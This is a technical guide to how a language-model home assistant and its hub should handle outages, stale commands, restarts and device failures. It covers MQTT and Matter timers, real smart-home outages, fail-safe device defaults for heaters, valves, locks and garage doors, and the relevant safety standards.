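| Contradicted | "The heater is still on. I sent 'off' twice, but the plug still shows 1,480 watts. Please unplug the heater." |
| Undecided | "I sent the command to close the garage door, but I don't know whether it closed. Its sensor last reported at 9.15. I haven't sent the command again. Please check the door." |

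The first message gives the time because the door may move again later. The second reports the failed retry and asks for something a person can do. The third mentions that the assistant hasn't repeated the command, so the resident knows what to expect before pressing a button.

If the sensor comes back online after an undecided result, the assistant should send an update. A resident who is driving back to check the garage would want to know that it is closed.

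## When the network, state data or hub is unavailable

Several undecided results in a row usually mean that part of the chain between the assistant and the device has stopped working. The assistant's next step should depend on which part failed. For example, the hub's automations still turn the heater off at night if the company that runs the language model has an outage, but not if the hub crashes.

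### Five losses and how to detect them

| What is lost | How the loss shows | Detection time | What still works | What to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The hub's request to the model fails or times out | Usually seconds, but only once somebody makes a request | Fixed voice commands, automations, apps, wall switches | Requests that only the model could interpret |
| Home's internet link | Test messages to outside servers get no reply | About three minutes, with one test a minute and three misses | Devices under local control, and a model that runs in the home | Commands to cloud devices, and actions that need approval from someone who is out |
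| Device maker's cloud | The hub's polls fail and that maker's devices become "unavailable" | One polling interval plus the timeout | Other makers' devices, and buttons on the affected ones | Commands to the affected devices, or commands that depend on their readings |
| Hub | Tool calls fail, and devices may receive the hub's last-will message | Up to 90 seconds over MQTT by default | Wall switches, timers inside devices, other controllers | All control of the home, including by another route |
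| One device or its state data | Its last-will message arrives, or an expected report doesn't | From about a minute to an hour | Everything else | Commands whose conditions need the missing reading |

Most of these methods rely on a heartbeat, a message that a device or program sends at regular intervals so that missing messages indicate a fault. Waiting for several missed messages before reporting a fault slows detection but prevents a false alarm at every brief dropout.

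MQTT has a built-in heartbeat for detecting lost connections. Devices and the hub exchange MQTT messages through a central program called a broker. When the heater's plug connects, it can give the broker a last-will message, such as "offline", to publish if the connection fails. The plug also sets a keep-alive time, the longest it may go without sending a message. Under the MQTT 5 standard from the industry body OASIS, the broker must close the connection if it receives nothing for one and a half times that period. With a keep-alive of 60 seconds, the broker publishes "offline" 90 seconds after the plug's last message. The plug can also set a delay before the broker publishes, so that short dropouts go unreported. A 30-second delay would extend the wait to two minutes.

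The hub leaves a last-will message too. Home Assistant's *MQTT* page lists a default keep-alive of 60 seconds for the hub, so a device that listens for the message can learn of a crash within about 90 seconds. But many households run the broker on the same computer as the hub. If that computer loses power, the broker also stops, and the standard lets it delay last-will messages until it restarts. Devices then have to notice that their own test messages get no reply.

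With Matter, how quickly a lost connection is detected depends mainly on the maximum interval between reports, which varies widely. A log in the forum thread *Having issues with Govee Bulb with Matter over Wifi* shows a maximum of 60 seconds for a light bulb, while one in *Thread device going unavailable* shows 600 seconds for another device. In June 2026, Home Assistant began replacing the software that produced both logs (*The Matter upgrade you’ve been waiting for*, 2026). A log from a week later, in *Matter / Thread onboarding and stability issues*, shows an interval of 69 seconds. A failed command can reveal the loss before the interval runs out.

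A heartbeat shows only that a device is connected. A plug whose relay has stuck keeps sending its messages on time.

An app can show a device as offline when the fault is elsewhere. In January 2026, the Google Home app showed many users' lights, switches and outlets as offline, whatever the brand, while cameras and speakers looked normal. Geo News' *Google Home outage* reports that Google traced the problem to its own servers and said users couldn't fix it. In a wider Google outage that August, rebooting or even resetting devices didn't help, according to International Business Times' *Google Nest and Home Devices Down?*. An assistant that can't tell which part has failed shouldn't advise a factory reset, which erases a device's settings and may leave the owner with more to fix.

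### What to refuse during a loss

When the model provider is down, the hub's own software has to handle requests. If it can't match a request to a fixed command, it should tell the user instead of running the nearest match.

If the internet connection fails while the family is out, the hub can't ask a resident to approve unlocking the front door, so it should keep the door locked. Otherwise, anyone could bypass the approval requirement by cutting the connection.

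When the hub fails, the assistant may still be able to reach a device another way, for instance if the heater's plug is also linked to Google Home. It shouldn't do so, because the family's limits on hours, occupancy and windows exist only in the hub.

A missing reading shouldn't block every command. If the window sensor is offline, the hub refuses to turn the heater on but still accepts "off". If the power meter is offline too, the hub reports the result as undecided.

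### The AWS outage of October 2025

DynamoDB, a database service run by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, failed at 11.48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that the database recovered at 2.40 a.m., but related faults continued until 2.20 p.m., more than fourteen hours after the first failure.

The Pod, Eight Sleep's bed system, which heats and cools the mattress, was one of the products that failed. Owners could control it only through the internet, so the beds stayed at their last setting. Some overheated and others stayed tilted, according to TweakTown's *No offline mode?*. BNN Bloomberg's *smart bed company reveals new outage mode after aws crash* (2025) reports that the chief executive apologised and that the next day the company began shipping a mode that lets the phone app control the bed over Bluetooth.

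Eight Sleep's *Making the Pod outage-proof* describes the later version, Backup Mode. It is designed to start automatically after five minutes without Wi-Fi. In a cloud outage, the company's staff turn it on for the affected beds, so the delay depends on how quickly they notice. Owners can then switch the bed on or off, change the temperature and flatten the base. The bedtime schedule doesn't start, and automatic temperature adjustment stops. Eight Sleep says it can't adjust the bed safely because it can't reliably detect sleep phases without its servers.

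The same division would suit a home assistant. Direct commands would keep working where a local connection exists, while decisions that need the missing data would wait.

### The Yandex outage of October 2026

Yandex runs Alice, a Russian voice assistant with its own smart-home platform. Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centres between 8 and 11 October 2026, and the smart-home faults began on 9 October, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» сообщил о восстановлении работы умного дома с «Алисой»* (2026). A Moscow resident told Kommersant (*Сервисы ушли в офлайн*, 2026) that their family had manual switches only in the bathroom, so they couldn't turn on the other lights.

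On 13 October Yandex told Kommersant that people could again operate lights and adjust temperatures. But the app might show the status of Yandex speakers late, cloud automations might start late or not at all, and sensor histories were missing. According to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» восстановил большую часть функций «Алисы AI» и умных устройств* (2026), Yandex reported a day later that smart-home control was fully restored, although partner companies' devices could still be unstable.

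After a partial recovery like this, an assistant that gets a response from the lamp might reasonably infer that the rest of the system works, including an automation that should have turned the heater off an hour ago. The hub therefore has to test commands, readings and schedules separately before it treats an outage as over.

### Commands that arrive hours late

Suppose the Wi-Fi fails at 6 p.m., and a minute later somebody asks the assistant to turn on the heater. The hub sends "on", but the broker can't deliver it. The family goes out at 7. When the Wi-Fi returns at 9, the plug reconnects, the broker delivers the command and the heater turns on in an empty house.

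MQTT can deliver a command long after it was sent. A device can ask the broker to keep its session open after a disconnection and deliver waiting messages later, and a message without an expiry time never expires. Commands sent with the "retain" flag are riskier because the broker stores the latest one and normally delivers it whenever the plug subscribes again. A retained "on" could therefore restart the heater after a power cut months later.

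Messages can also wait for several hours in large cloud services. During the AWS outage, one system that processes queued messages began to fail shortly before midnight. Engineers restored it at 4.40 a.m. and it cleared the backlog by 6 a.m., so the oldest messages could have waited about six hours. AWS doesn't say whether any of them controlled home devices. If a manufacturer had sent heater commands through such a queue with no expiry time, heaters could have turned on hours after the commands were sent.

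An expiry time prevents most of this. The standard requires the broker to delete its copy of a message if the expiry time passes before delivery has started. Home Assistant has a setting that adds an expiry time to the commands it sends to an MQTT device. With a limit of 30 seconds, the broker would have deleted the heater command before 6.02 p.m. The assistant should then tell the resident that the command has expired and won't run later. Otherwise somebody may go out expecting to return to a warm house, or stay in to stop the heater from starting.

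The expiry time limits only how long a command waits at the broker. If the connection fails after delivery has begun, the command may or may not have taken effect, so the hub should check for a state reading before doing anything else. Reconnection can also produce duplicates, because MQTT's "at least once" setting allows the same command to arrive twice. The second copy may not be marked as a repeat, and it could undo a "toggle".

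A condition can stop being true while a command waits. The AWS outage began this way. Several copies of a program were updating the database's internet addresses, and each checked only once, before starting, that its plan was newer than the one in force. One copy was delayed so long that another installed a much newer plan before it finished, and the slow copy overwrote that plan with its old one. A clean-up process then deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the database.

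A hub makes the same mistake if it confirms that the window is closed, queues "heater on" and never checks again. It should check the window immediately before sending the command, and give the command a short expiry time so that little can change afterwards.

### Old readings after a restart

When Home Assistant restarts, devices that it discovered through MQTT are "unavailable" until it receives new discovery messages from them. It then shows a sensor's retained reading immediately if the broker has one, or "unknown" if not, as Home Assistant's *MQTT binary sensor* explains.

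After a restart, showing a sensor's state as "unknown" is less convenient than showing its last retained reading, but safer. A retained reading may be hours old, and the broker can keep it even after the sensor has permanently failed. Suppose the garage sensor reports "closed" at noon and then its battery dies. Somebody opens the door at 1 p.m., and the hub restarts at 2 p.m. The hub receives "closed" from the broker and may stamp it with the restart time, so the reading looks two hours newer than it is. If the sensor had registered a last-will message that the broker also retained, the hub could have shown "unavailable" instead.

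The "last reported" time doesn't reliably show whether an MQTT device's reading is current. By default it doesn't count repeated values, though an option called force update changes this. A sensor that includes the time of measurement in each message avoids the problem.

Better still, devices can send a fresh reading when the hub comes back. Home Assistant publishes "online" when its MQTT service starts, and devices can use this as a signal to announce themselves and report their state. It recommends a random delay before the announcements so that they don't all reach the broker together. AWS had this problem on a much larger scale after a database outage. So many servers tried to re-register that their attempts timed out and rejoined the queue, until engineers slowed the incoming work and restarted some machines.

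### Automations that run when a device returns

A device can trigger an automation by reconnecting. Suppose a rule starts the heater when the hall sensor changes to "occupied". If the sensor disconnects and reconnects while somebody is in the hall, its state changes from "unavailable" to "occupied", and a trigger that doesn't check the previous state will start the heater as if someone had just arrived.

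In the forum thread *IKEA ALPSUGA (Matter / Thread) becomes unavailable frequently*, a user describes an air-quality monitor that dropped out several times an hour, typically for two or three minutes and sometimes for more than fifteen. If an occupancy sensor had the same fault, it could restart a heater that the family had turned off each time it reconnected and reported "occupied". The owner can prevent this by making the automation trigger only on a change from "clear" to "occupied".

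The fault is worse when combined with a retained reading. The broker might supply an "occupied" reading from that morning, and the heater would start even though everyone had left.

### Missed and repeated schedules

A rule that turns the heater off at 11 p.m. doesn't run if the hub is off at that time. Software that tries to catch up on missed commands can send one twice if the hub crashed after sending it but before recording it.

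For the heater, the owner can avoid both problems by writing the rule as a condition to maintain: the heater is off between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. The hub checks this when it starts and every few minutes afterward, and repeating the "off" command does no harm. A single event, such as opening the garage for a delivery at 8 a.m., can't be written this way. If the hub misses the scheduled time, it should leave the door closed and notify someone, because by 10 the driver will have gone.

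After any outage, the hub could work through these steps:

1. Delete every waiting command and cancel any task that the assistant had not finished.
2. Ask each device for a new reading, and treat its state as unknown until one arrives.
3. Apply the rules that switch things off, such as the heater's night hours.
4. Accept new requests to start or open something only when the readings they depend on are current.
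5. Tell the household what it missed, and wait for a new request before moving a door or starting the heater.

Cancelling unfinished tasks is especially important with a language model, because it might otherwise act on pre-outage readings still in the conversation. If the resident still wants the heater on, asking again takes a few seconds.

### Local and cloud systems compared

The table compares three common arrangements. In the first, a cloud assistant controls devices through their makers' servers. In the other two, Home Assistant controls devices directly over the home network.

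| Loss | Cloud assistant, cloud devices | Local hub, cloud model | Local hub, local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Voice control fails, but the app may work | Fixed commands and automations work | No effect |
| Internet link | Mostly physical controls | Fixed commands and automations work | No effect inside the home |
| Device maker's cloud | That maker's devices stop responding | No effect on basic control | No effect on basic control |
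| Hub | An outage of the platform stops nearly everything | Physical controls, device timers and other controllers work | Same as with a cloud model |
| One device | That device is lost | That device is lost | That device is lost |

The local hub accounts for most of the difference. Assist can handle "turn off the heater" without a language model if speech recognition also runs in the home. The only further benefit of a local language model is that it can handle loosely worded requests, though small models do this less accurately than larger ones.

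A model that appears to be local may run on a remote server. Home Assistant's *llama.cpp* connection is named after a program for running models at home, but according to its page, it works equally well with a remote server, including DeepSeek's cloud service. If the model does run at home but shares a computer with the hub, a failed power supply stops both.

Cloud platforms can run some functions locally. *Сбой Яндекса и Алисы* (2026), electrikman.ru's guide for electricians and homeowners, cites Yandex's instructions for automations that run without the internet. These automations work with supported Zigbee and Matter devices connected directly to a compatible Yandex speaker or hub, but generally not with devices linked through another company's hub. Two speaker models also accept a limited set of voice commands offline.

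Local control also helps when a manufacturer closes its service permanently. Belkin shut down the cloud service for many of its Wemo devices in January 2026, and the app stopped working. Tom's Guide's *What happens to your smart home devices when the company vanishes?* (2026) reports that devices could continue working locally if their owners had set them up with Apple's HomeKit before the shutdown.

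None of the arrangements in the table works well when the hub is unavailable. Pairing the lamp with a second Matter controller provides another way to control it. A key is a better backup for the front-door lock, because a second controller would bypass the hub's limits every day for the sake of convenience during a rare failure.

An owner can find out which commands need the internet by unplugging the router's internet cable for ten minutes and trying each one. Switching off the hub for another ten minutes and trying them again shows which commands need the hub.

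### Can a language model improvise a recovery?

Instead of following fixed steps, a hub could ask the model to work out what to do after a failure. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested this at Oregon State University alongside their rerun of HomeBench. They built a set of 50 failure cases in ten categories, including power cuts, cloud outages, sensors that disagree, half-finished automations and threats to life. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the cases and the researchers checked each one by hand. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez report F1 scores on 25 of them:

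| Model | Plain prompt | Tuned prompt | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 47.0 | 47.7 | 48.6 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.8 | 45.0 | 44.7 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.7 | 45.0 | 46.6 | 41.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.2 | 45.2 | 42.3 | 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.2 | 41.2 | 41.3 | 41.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41.2 | 35.3 | 37.6 | 33.2 |

The scores run from 33.2 to 48.6 per cent, low enough that a recovery could easily leave out a step such as turning off the heater.

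The researchers' figures hardly support their conclusion that loops such as ReAct and Reflexion help with failures, or their recommendation to use agents for this work. Averaged over the six models, the plain prompt scored 43.4, ReAct 43.5 and Reflexion 42.3. Each individual score has a margin of error of 5 to 10 points, larger than any gain from a loop.

The low scores are a reason for caution about improvised recovery, but they may overstate how badly models handle failures. With a plain prompt, the same six models ranged from 34 to 87 per cent on HomeBench's mixed instructions, yet here they all fell between 41 and 47. Strong and weak models may have scored almost the same because of the scoring method. A power cut can have several sensible responses, and a model's F1 score drops if it chooses one that differs from the reference answer. None of the six is among the leading models of December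 2026. The researchers also didn't run a set of fixed rules on the same cases, so the test can't show that rules would have done better.

The stronger argument for fixed rules, which doesn't depend on this test, is that these failures can also affect the model. A cloud model can't be reached when the internet link fails, and a local one may stop with the hub. Even a model that is still running has to work from old or missing readings. The five losses are also predictable enough for an owner to choose and test the responses in advance. A model can help draft those rules.

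Fixed rules will miss some failures, such as an update that changes how a sensor reports its state. A model could help diagnose these if it has read-only access to the logs and a person decides what to change. A wrong diagnosis would then waste that person's time, but it wouldn't turn on a heater.

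## Safe defaults built into devices

Recovery rules that run in the hub don't work when the hub is down. If the network is down too, only the plug, the heater itself or somebody in the room can turn off a running heater. The last protection therefore has to be built into the device and work without the assistant, the hub or the network.

### The safe state depends on the device

Switching everything off would be a simple default, but it would be wrong for many devices:

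| Device | Usual safe state | When that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Keeps its setting, and the wall switch still works | Rarely |
| Space heater | Off | It is the only heat for someone who can't cope with cold |
| Central heating | A low temperature that prevents freezing | The boiler itself is faulty |
| Water valve | Closed | It supplies fire sprinklers |
| Front-door lock | Locked from outside, opens by hand from inside | Someone needs to get in to help |
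| Garage door | Still, or reversing if it touches something while closing | An open door exposes the house all night |
| Plug for a freezer | On | The freezer's wiring is faulty |

Keeping the last setting is fine for a lamp, but it is how some of the Eight Sleep beds overheated during the AWS outage.

A default is most dependable when the device can reach it without power. In a normally closed solenoid valve, a spring shuts off the water when the current stops. A motorised valve without a battery or a spring stays where it was, so a power cut can leave it open. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter Device Library Specification* (2025) leaves a valve's start-up behaviour and its "safe state" to the manufacturer, so two Matter valves may behave differently when the power returns. The specification strongly recommends that a valve restart for an update only while it is closed, and ignore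 requests to open until it has finished.

### Locks that fail safe and locks that fail secure

"Fail safe" has a narrower meaning for locks than it does in general. A fail-safe lock unlocks when it loses power, and a fail-secure lock stays locked. A magnetic lock is fail safe by nature, because the magnet holds the door only while current flows. An electric strike, the part of a door frame that releases the latch, comes in both kinds.

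A fail-secure lock stays locked when it loses power, so if a fire cuts the power, it can trap people inside unless they have another way to open it. A fail-safe lock avoids this by unlocking, but a burglar can then get in by cutting the power.

The usual solution is a handle or thumb-turn on the inside that withdraws the bolt mechanically, whatever the electronics are doing, while the outside stays locked. Building codes commonly require that people can leave without a key or a code. A lock that needs a key on the inside prevents this, even if it is connected to a hub.

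Many smart locks for house doors are battery-powered deadbolts, which fit neither description because the bolt stays where it is when the battery dies. A door that was unlocked at the time stays unlocked until somebody turns the bolt by hand. The example household should take the batteries out once to check that the thumb-turn still works, and leave a spare key with a neighbour.

### A command that ends by itself

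When the hub turns on the heater's plug with an ordinary "on" command, the plug stays on until another command arrives. Matter also has an "on with timed off" command, which includes a time limit. The plug counts down and switches itself off, even if it receives nothing more from the hub.

Every Matter smart plug must support this command. The requirement is easy to miss because the standard puts the command in a feature called "Lighting", which the device library makes mandatory for plugs as well as lights. The hub doesn't have to use the command, though, and many apps offer only a plain "on".

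The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter Application Cluster Specification* (2023) sets out how the command works. It has three parts:

- **On time.** The plug counts this down in tenths of a second. The largest value the command accepts is 65,534, or about 109 minutes.
- **Off wait time.** If somebody turns the plug off before the limit, it ignores further timed "on" commands for this long. The standard's example is a person who switches off the light on leaving a room, where the occupancy sensor would otherwise turn it back on.
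- **Accept only when on.** If the hub sets this option, a plug that is off discards the command.

If a new timed command arrives while the plug is on, the plug keeps the longer of the remaining time and the new time. For example, if 25 minutes are left and a resident says "just ten more minutes", sending a ten-minute command changes nothing. The standard allows the hub to write the shorter time directly into the plug's timer instead.

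These rules come from Matter 1.2. Matter.js, an open-source implementation with definitions generated from version 1.5.1, describes the command in the same terms. The newest version is 1.6, from June 2026, and the Connectivity Standards Alliance's list of what is new doesn't mention any change to these timers.

### How long the heater runs after the hub fails

A time limit alone would turn the heater off every half hour, even while the family was sitting beside it. The hub can prevent this by renewing the limit before it expires. If the renewals stop, the plug turns the heater off, much as a train brakes when its driver stops pressing a safety pedal.

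Suppose the hub turns on the heater at 6 p.m. with a limit of 30 minutes and renews it every 10 minutes. The last renewal before the crash arrives at 6.20, so the plug switches off at 6.50:

| Hub fails at | Heater switches off at | Time on without the hub |
|---|---|---|
| 6.20, just after the renewal | 6.50 | 30 minutes |
| 6.24 | 6.50 | 26 minutes |
| 6.30, just before the next renewal | 6.50 | 20 minutes |

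If the limit is *L* minutes and the hub renews it every *R* minutes, the heater runs for between *L* − *R* and *L* minutes after the hub fails. Here that is 20 to 30 minutes, and 25 on average if the hub is equally likely to fail at any moment. The same range applies if the hub is working but the network has failed. This assumes that no old renewal is still waiting to be delivered, because a late one would start another 30 minutes when it reached the plug.

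The settings also determine how many renewal messages can be lost before the heater switches off. If the plug misses one renewal, the next arrives with 10 minutes to spare. If it misses two, the third is due just as the limit runs out, and the heater may switch off. A limit of 35 minutes would avoid this and add only five minutes to the worst case.

Renewals should use the "accept only when on" option. Otherwise, if a resident switches the heater off with the button on the plug, the next renewal would turn it back on within 10 minutes. The first command has to omit the option, or it couldn't start the heater.

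The timer doesn't protect against a hub that is working but following a bad rule. A program that renews the timer every 10 minutes without checking anything would keep the heater on for a week. Before each renewal, the hub should recheck that somebody is home and the window is closed, and after perhaps two hours it should stop renewing and wait for a resident to ask again. The hub should do this itself instead of querying the model each time, so that an outage at the model's provider doesn't turn the heating off.

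The half-hour limit shortens the time in which a towel can fall on an unattended heater, but a fire can still start within that time.

The owner can test the arrangement by plugging a lamp into the heater's smart plug, asking the assistant to turn it on, and then disconnecting the hub. If the lamp is still on after 35 minutes, the hub is probably sending a plain "on". Plugs that don't use Matter may have an automatic-off setting in the maker's app. Repeating the test with the internet cable also unplugged shows whether that timer runs in the plug or on the maker's servers.

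### When the power comes back

A power cut can remove the time limit. Matter plugs have a start-up setting with four choices: off, on, the previous state, or the opposite of the previous state. The manufacturer chooses the default. The specification requires the plug to remember across a restart whether it was on, but not how much time was left. A plug set to return to its previous state could therefore turn the heater back on with no time limit.

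The hub normally restores a lost limit at its next renewal, but a power cut usually takes the hub down too, and it may restart later than the plug or not at all. The start-up setting on the heater's plug should therefore be "off".

The start-up setting doesn't apply when the plug restarts for a software update. The plug has to return to the state it was in before the restart, so the owner should let it update only when the heater is off.

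### Timers for valves, locks and cooking appliances

Matter's timers differ by device type. In this table, "required" means that the device must support the timer, but the person or software controlling the device doesn't have to use it.

| Device | Timer | Status in Matter | If nobody sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart plug | On with timed off | Required | Stays on |
| Water valve | Open duration, with a default duration | Required | Stays open |
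| Door lock | Automatic relock time | Optional | Depends on the lock |
| Door lock | Unlock with timeout | Optional | The lock's own relock time applies, if it has one |

Suppose the household adds a valve for the garden hose. The assistant can send "open" with a duration of 900 seconds (15 minutes), after which the valve closes itself. If the command gives no duration, the valve uses its stored default. If no default is stored, the valve stays open until a person or an automation closes it, according to Matter.js. The owner should therefore store a default, such as 20 minutes.

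The countdown is simple to test. Pigweed, a Google project for embedded software, hosts a copy of Matter's test code that opens a valve for five seconds and waits six. A household could run the same test with a bucket to catch the water. The valve doesn't report each second of the countdown, so the hub has to request the time remaining.

The front door's automatic relock time is the number of seconds the lock waits after unlocking before it locks again. Zero disables it. According to Matter.js, the setting applies to every unlocking, whether by the assistant, a key or the thumb-turn. "Unlock with timeout" overrides the setting for a single unlocking. It would suit the repair engineer's visit. Once a resident has approved the request, the hub sends "unlock for 60 seconds", and the door locks again on time even if the hub then crashes. If the lock doesn't support this command, the hub has to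 send a separate "lock" command afterwards, which it can't do if it has failed.

Neither setting ensures that the door is shut, and a door position sensor is also optional in Matter. After a power interruption, the lock may also be unable to report its state until it has moved the bolt once.

Cooking appliances have stricter rules. A Matter cooktop must accept a remote "off" but must not accept a remote "on" or "toggle". The Connectivity Standards Alliance explains that some regions allow hardly any remote commands for non-induction cooktops, and that "off" is allowed so that someone who has left home with the cooktop on can turn it off. A malfunctioning assistant could therefore interrupt cooking on such a cooktop but couldn't start a fire by turning it on. The same restriction would be a good default for a space heater, but a smart plug has to accept "on" as well.

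### What a garage door does on its own

A timer isn't enough for a garage door, because closing it can be more dangerous than leaving it open. If the hub crashes while the door is closing, the opener has to finish closing it without the hub, and stop or reverse if somebody is in the way. On contact, reversing is usually better than stopping, since a stopped door could trap a person or an animal underneath it.

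The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.5 Introduces Cameras, Closures, and Enhanced Energy Management Capabilities* describes a common model for garage doors, gates and window coverings, new in version 1.5. The model has commands to move to a position and to stop, but no command to open for ten minutes and then close. A door can report that an obstacle is blocking it, or that a sensor such as a light beam has found it unsafe to move. These reports help the assistant explain why the door is still open, but they arrive over the network, so the opener itself has to reverse the door when something is in the way.

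A "success" reply to "stop" is also weak evidence of the door's state, because Matter.js specifies that the door always returns "success", whatever state it was in when the command arrived. If someone moves the door by hand while the opener has no power, the opener may afterwards report its position as unknown, which is much safer than repeating the last position it recorded.

### Cut-outs and manual override

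The plug's timer can't cut the power if the relay contacts have stuck together. The remaining protection is in the heater, and it doesn't depend on any software in the home:

- A thermostat controls the room's temperature but isn't a safety device.
- A thermal cut-out opens the circuit when the heater becomes abnormally hot, for example because a towel blocks the air. Some reset themselves when they cool, so the heater can start again under the same towel. Others stay open until a person resets them.
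- A thermal fuse melts once and has to be replaced.
- A tip-over switch cuts the power when the heater falls.

A thermal cut-out measures the temperature inside the heater, so it may not open when a curtain hangs a few centimetres in front of a radiant bar. For this reason, the instructions for many portable heaters warn against using them with a timer, a separate remote control or anything else that switches them on automatically. If the example heater carries that warning, as it may well do, the allowlist should offer only a script that turns the plug off, so that the assistant can't turn the heater on.

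Manual override means a person at the device can take control without a phone or the hub. A smart plug needs a button, a valve needs a handle, a front door needs a thumb-turn, and a garage opener needs a release that lets someone lift the door by hand. The override also has to last, because if an automation reverses it a few minutes later, the resident will eventually unplug the device.

### What product standards and laws require

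Heaters and garage doors fall under rules that are much older than Matter and cover fire and injury. Newer rules for connected products mostly cover security and outages.

| Rule | Relevant requirement | Status and dates |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 60335-1, the international safety standard for household appliances | A time limit before remote operation starts, with exceptions | Sixth edition published in 2020; binding only through national or regional rules |
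| UL 325, the US safety standard for door and gate openers | Reversal on contact; a warning before unattended closing | US law has required protection against trapping people in home openers made since 1 January 1993 |
| ETSI EN 303 645, the European security standard for consumer connected devices | Devices should keep working locally without a network | Published in 2020, revised in 2024; voluntary |
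| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Essential and basic functions must remain available after an incident | In force since 10 December 2024; main duties apply from 11 December 2027 |

IEC 60335-1 comes closest to requiring commands that end on their own. Before an appliance can start remotely, someone must set its running time, unless it switches off at the end of a cycle or can run continuously without danger. Controls on the appliance must take priority over remote ones. Someone must also switch the appliance to remote mode by hand, and the appliance must show that it is in that mode, except where remote use creates no hazard.

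Probably none of this applies to the example heater. Its maker designed it for someone in the room to use, and the family made it remotely controlled by adding a plug. The plug can't distinguish a heater from a lamp. A heater with its own remote control is a better choice, because its maker had to consider what happens when nobody is there.

UL 325 treats closing a garage door from an app as unattended operation. The opener must sound an alarm and flash a light for at least five seconds before the door moves. It must also reverse the door when it hits an obstruction, and home openers need a further safeguard, such as a light beam across the doorway. These requirements apply to the opener, so they hold whether the command came from a resident, an assistant or an attacker. An add-on controller that presses the button of an old opener must supply its own alarm, and the owner should check that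 it does.

The European security standard's provisions on outages are all recommendations that devices should keep working locally when the network fails and recover cleanly when power returns. The United Kingdom made parts of the standard compulsory on 29 April 2024, but only those on passwords, reporting of security flaws and the length of support. A smart plug that stops responding whenever its maker's cloud service is down can therefore still be legal there.

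The Cyber Resilience Act is stronger because it is law. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. The Act lists smart door locks and general-purpose virtual assistants for the home as important products, which face stricter checks before sale. But most of its duties won't apply to devices sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them, so it will do little for smart plugs already in people's homes.

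A function can remain available through an outage even when that is unsafe. For example, a heater may stay on when the family needs it to turn off. None of the connected-product rules in the table specifies which state is safe for which device.

### When the default does the harm

A default can also cause harm. If the hub fails on a February night, the heater switches off within half an hour, and the room may be very cold by morning. A healthy adult can fetch another blanket, but the cold can be dangerous for a baby or a frail person. In an empty house, the pipes may freeze and burst.

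This objection is a good reason not to rely on one smart plug for essential heat, but it is a weak argument against the time limit. Without the limit, the family would be trusting an unattended plug-in heater to run safely for as long as the hub was down. It is better to let the assistant control the extra warmth in the evening and have a thermostat that works without the hub keep the house above a minimum temperature.

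A simple frost thermostat can protect pipes by starting the boiler at around 5°C. An electrician can connect it in parallel with the smart thermostat, so that either one can start the boiler. The frost thermostat then still works if the smart thermostat fails with its contacts open. For a person who can't tolerate the cold, the room needs fixed heating with its own thermostat, and perhaps a battery-powered thermometer with an alarm, because the hub can't send a warning when it is down.

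A default can also act too often. If the Wi-Fi drops out for 25 minutes several times a week, the heater will keep going off, and somebody will disable the time limit. With a 60-minute limit and the same renewals, the heater could stay on through four missed renewals in a row, but it could also run for an hour after a real failure. Fixing the Wi-Fi would be better than extending the limit.

Automatic relocking needs the same care. If the door relocks after 30 seconds, a resident who takes out the bins without a key is locked out, perhaps with a child inside and something on the stove. A five-minute delay causes fewer lockouts and still gives much of the protection against a door left unlocked. A keypad or a spare key with a neighbour lets the resident back in if a lockout does happen. Some locks also have a privacy button that stops anyone opening them from outside, which might keep out a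 carer in an emergency.

The household shouldn't have its garage door close automatically when the hub fails. An open garage may lead to a theft, but the hub can't check a camera while it is down, so only the opener's sensors would keep the door from closing on someone or something. If the door stays open and a phone alert tells the family that the hub is offline, someone can go and look.
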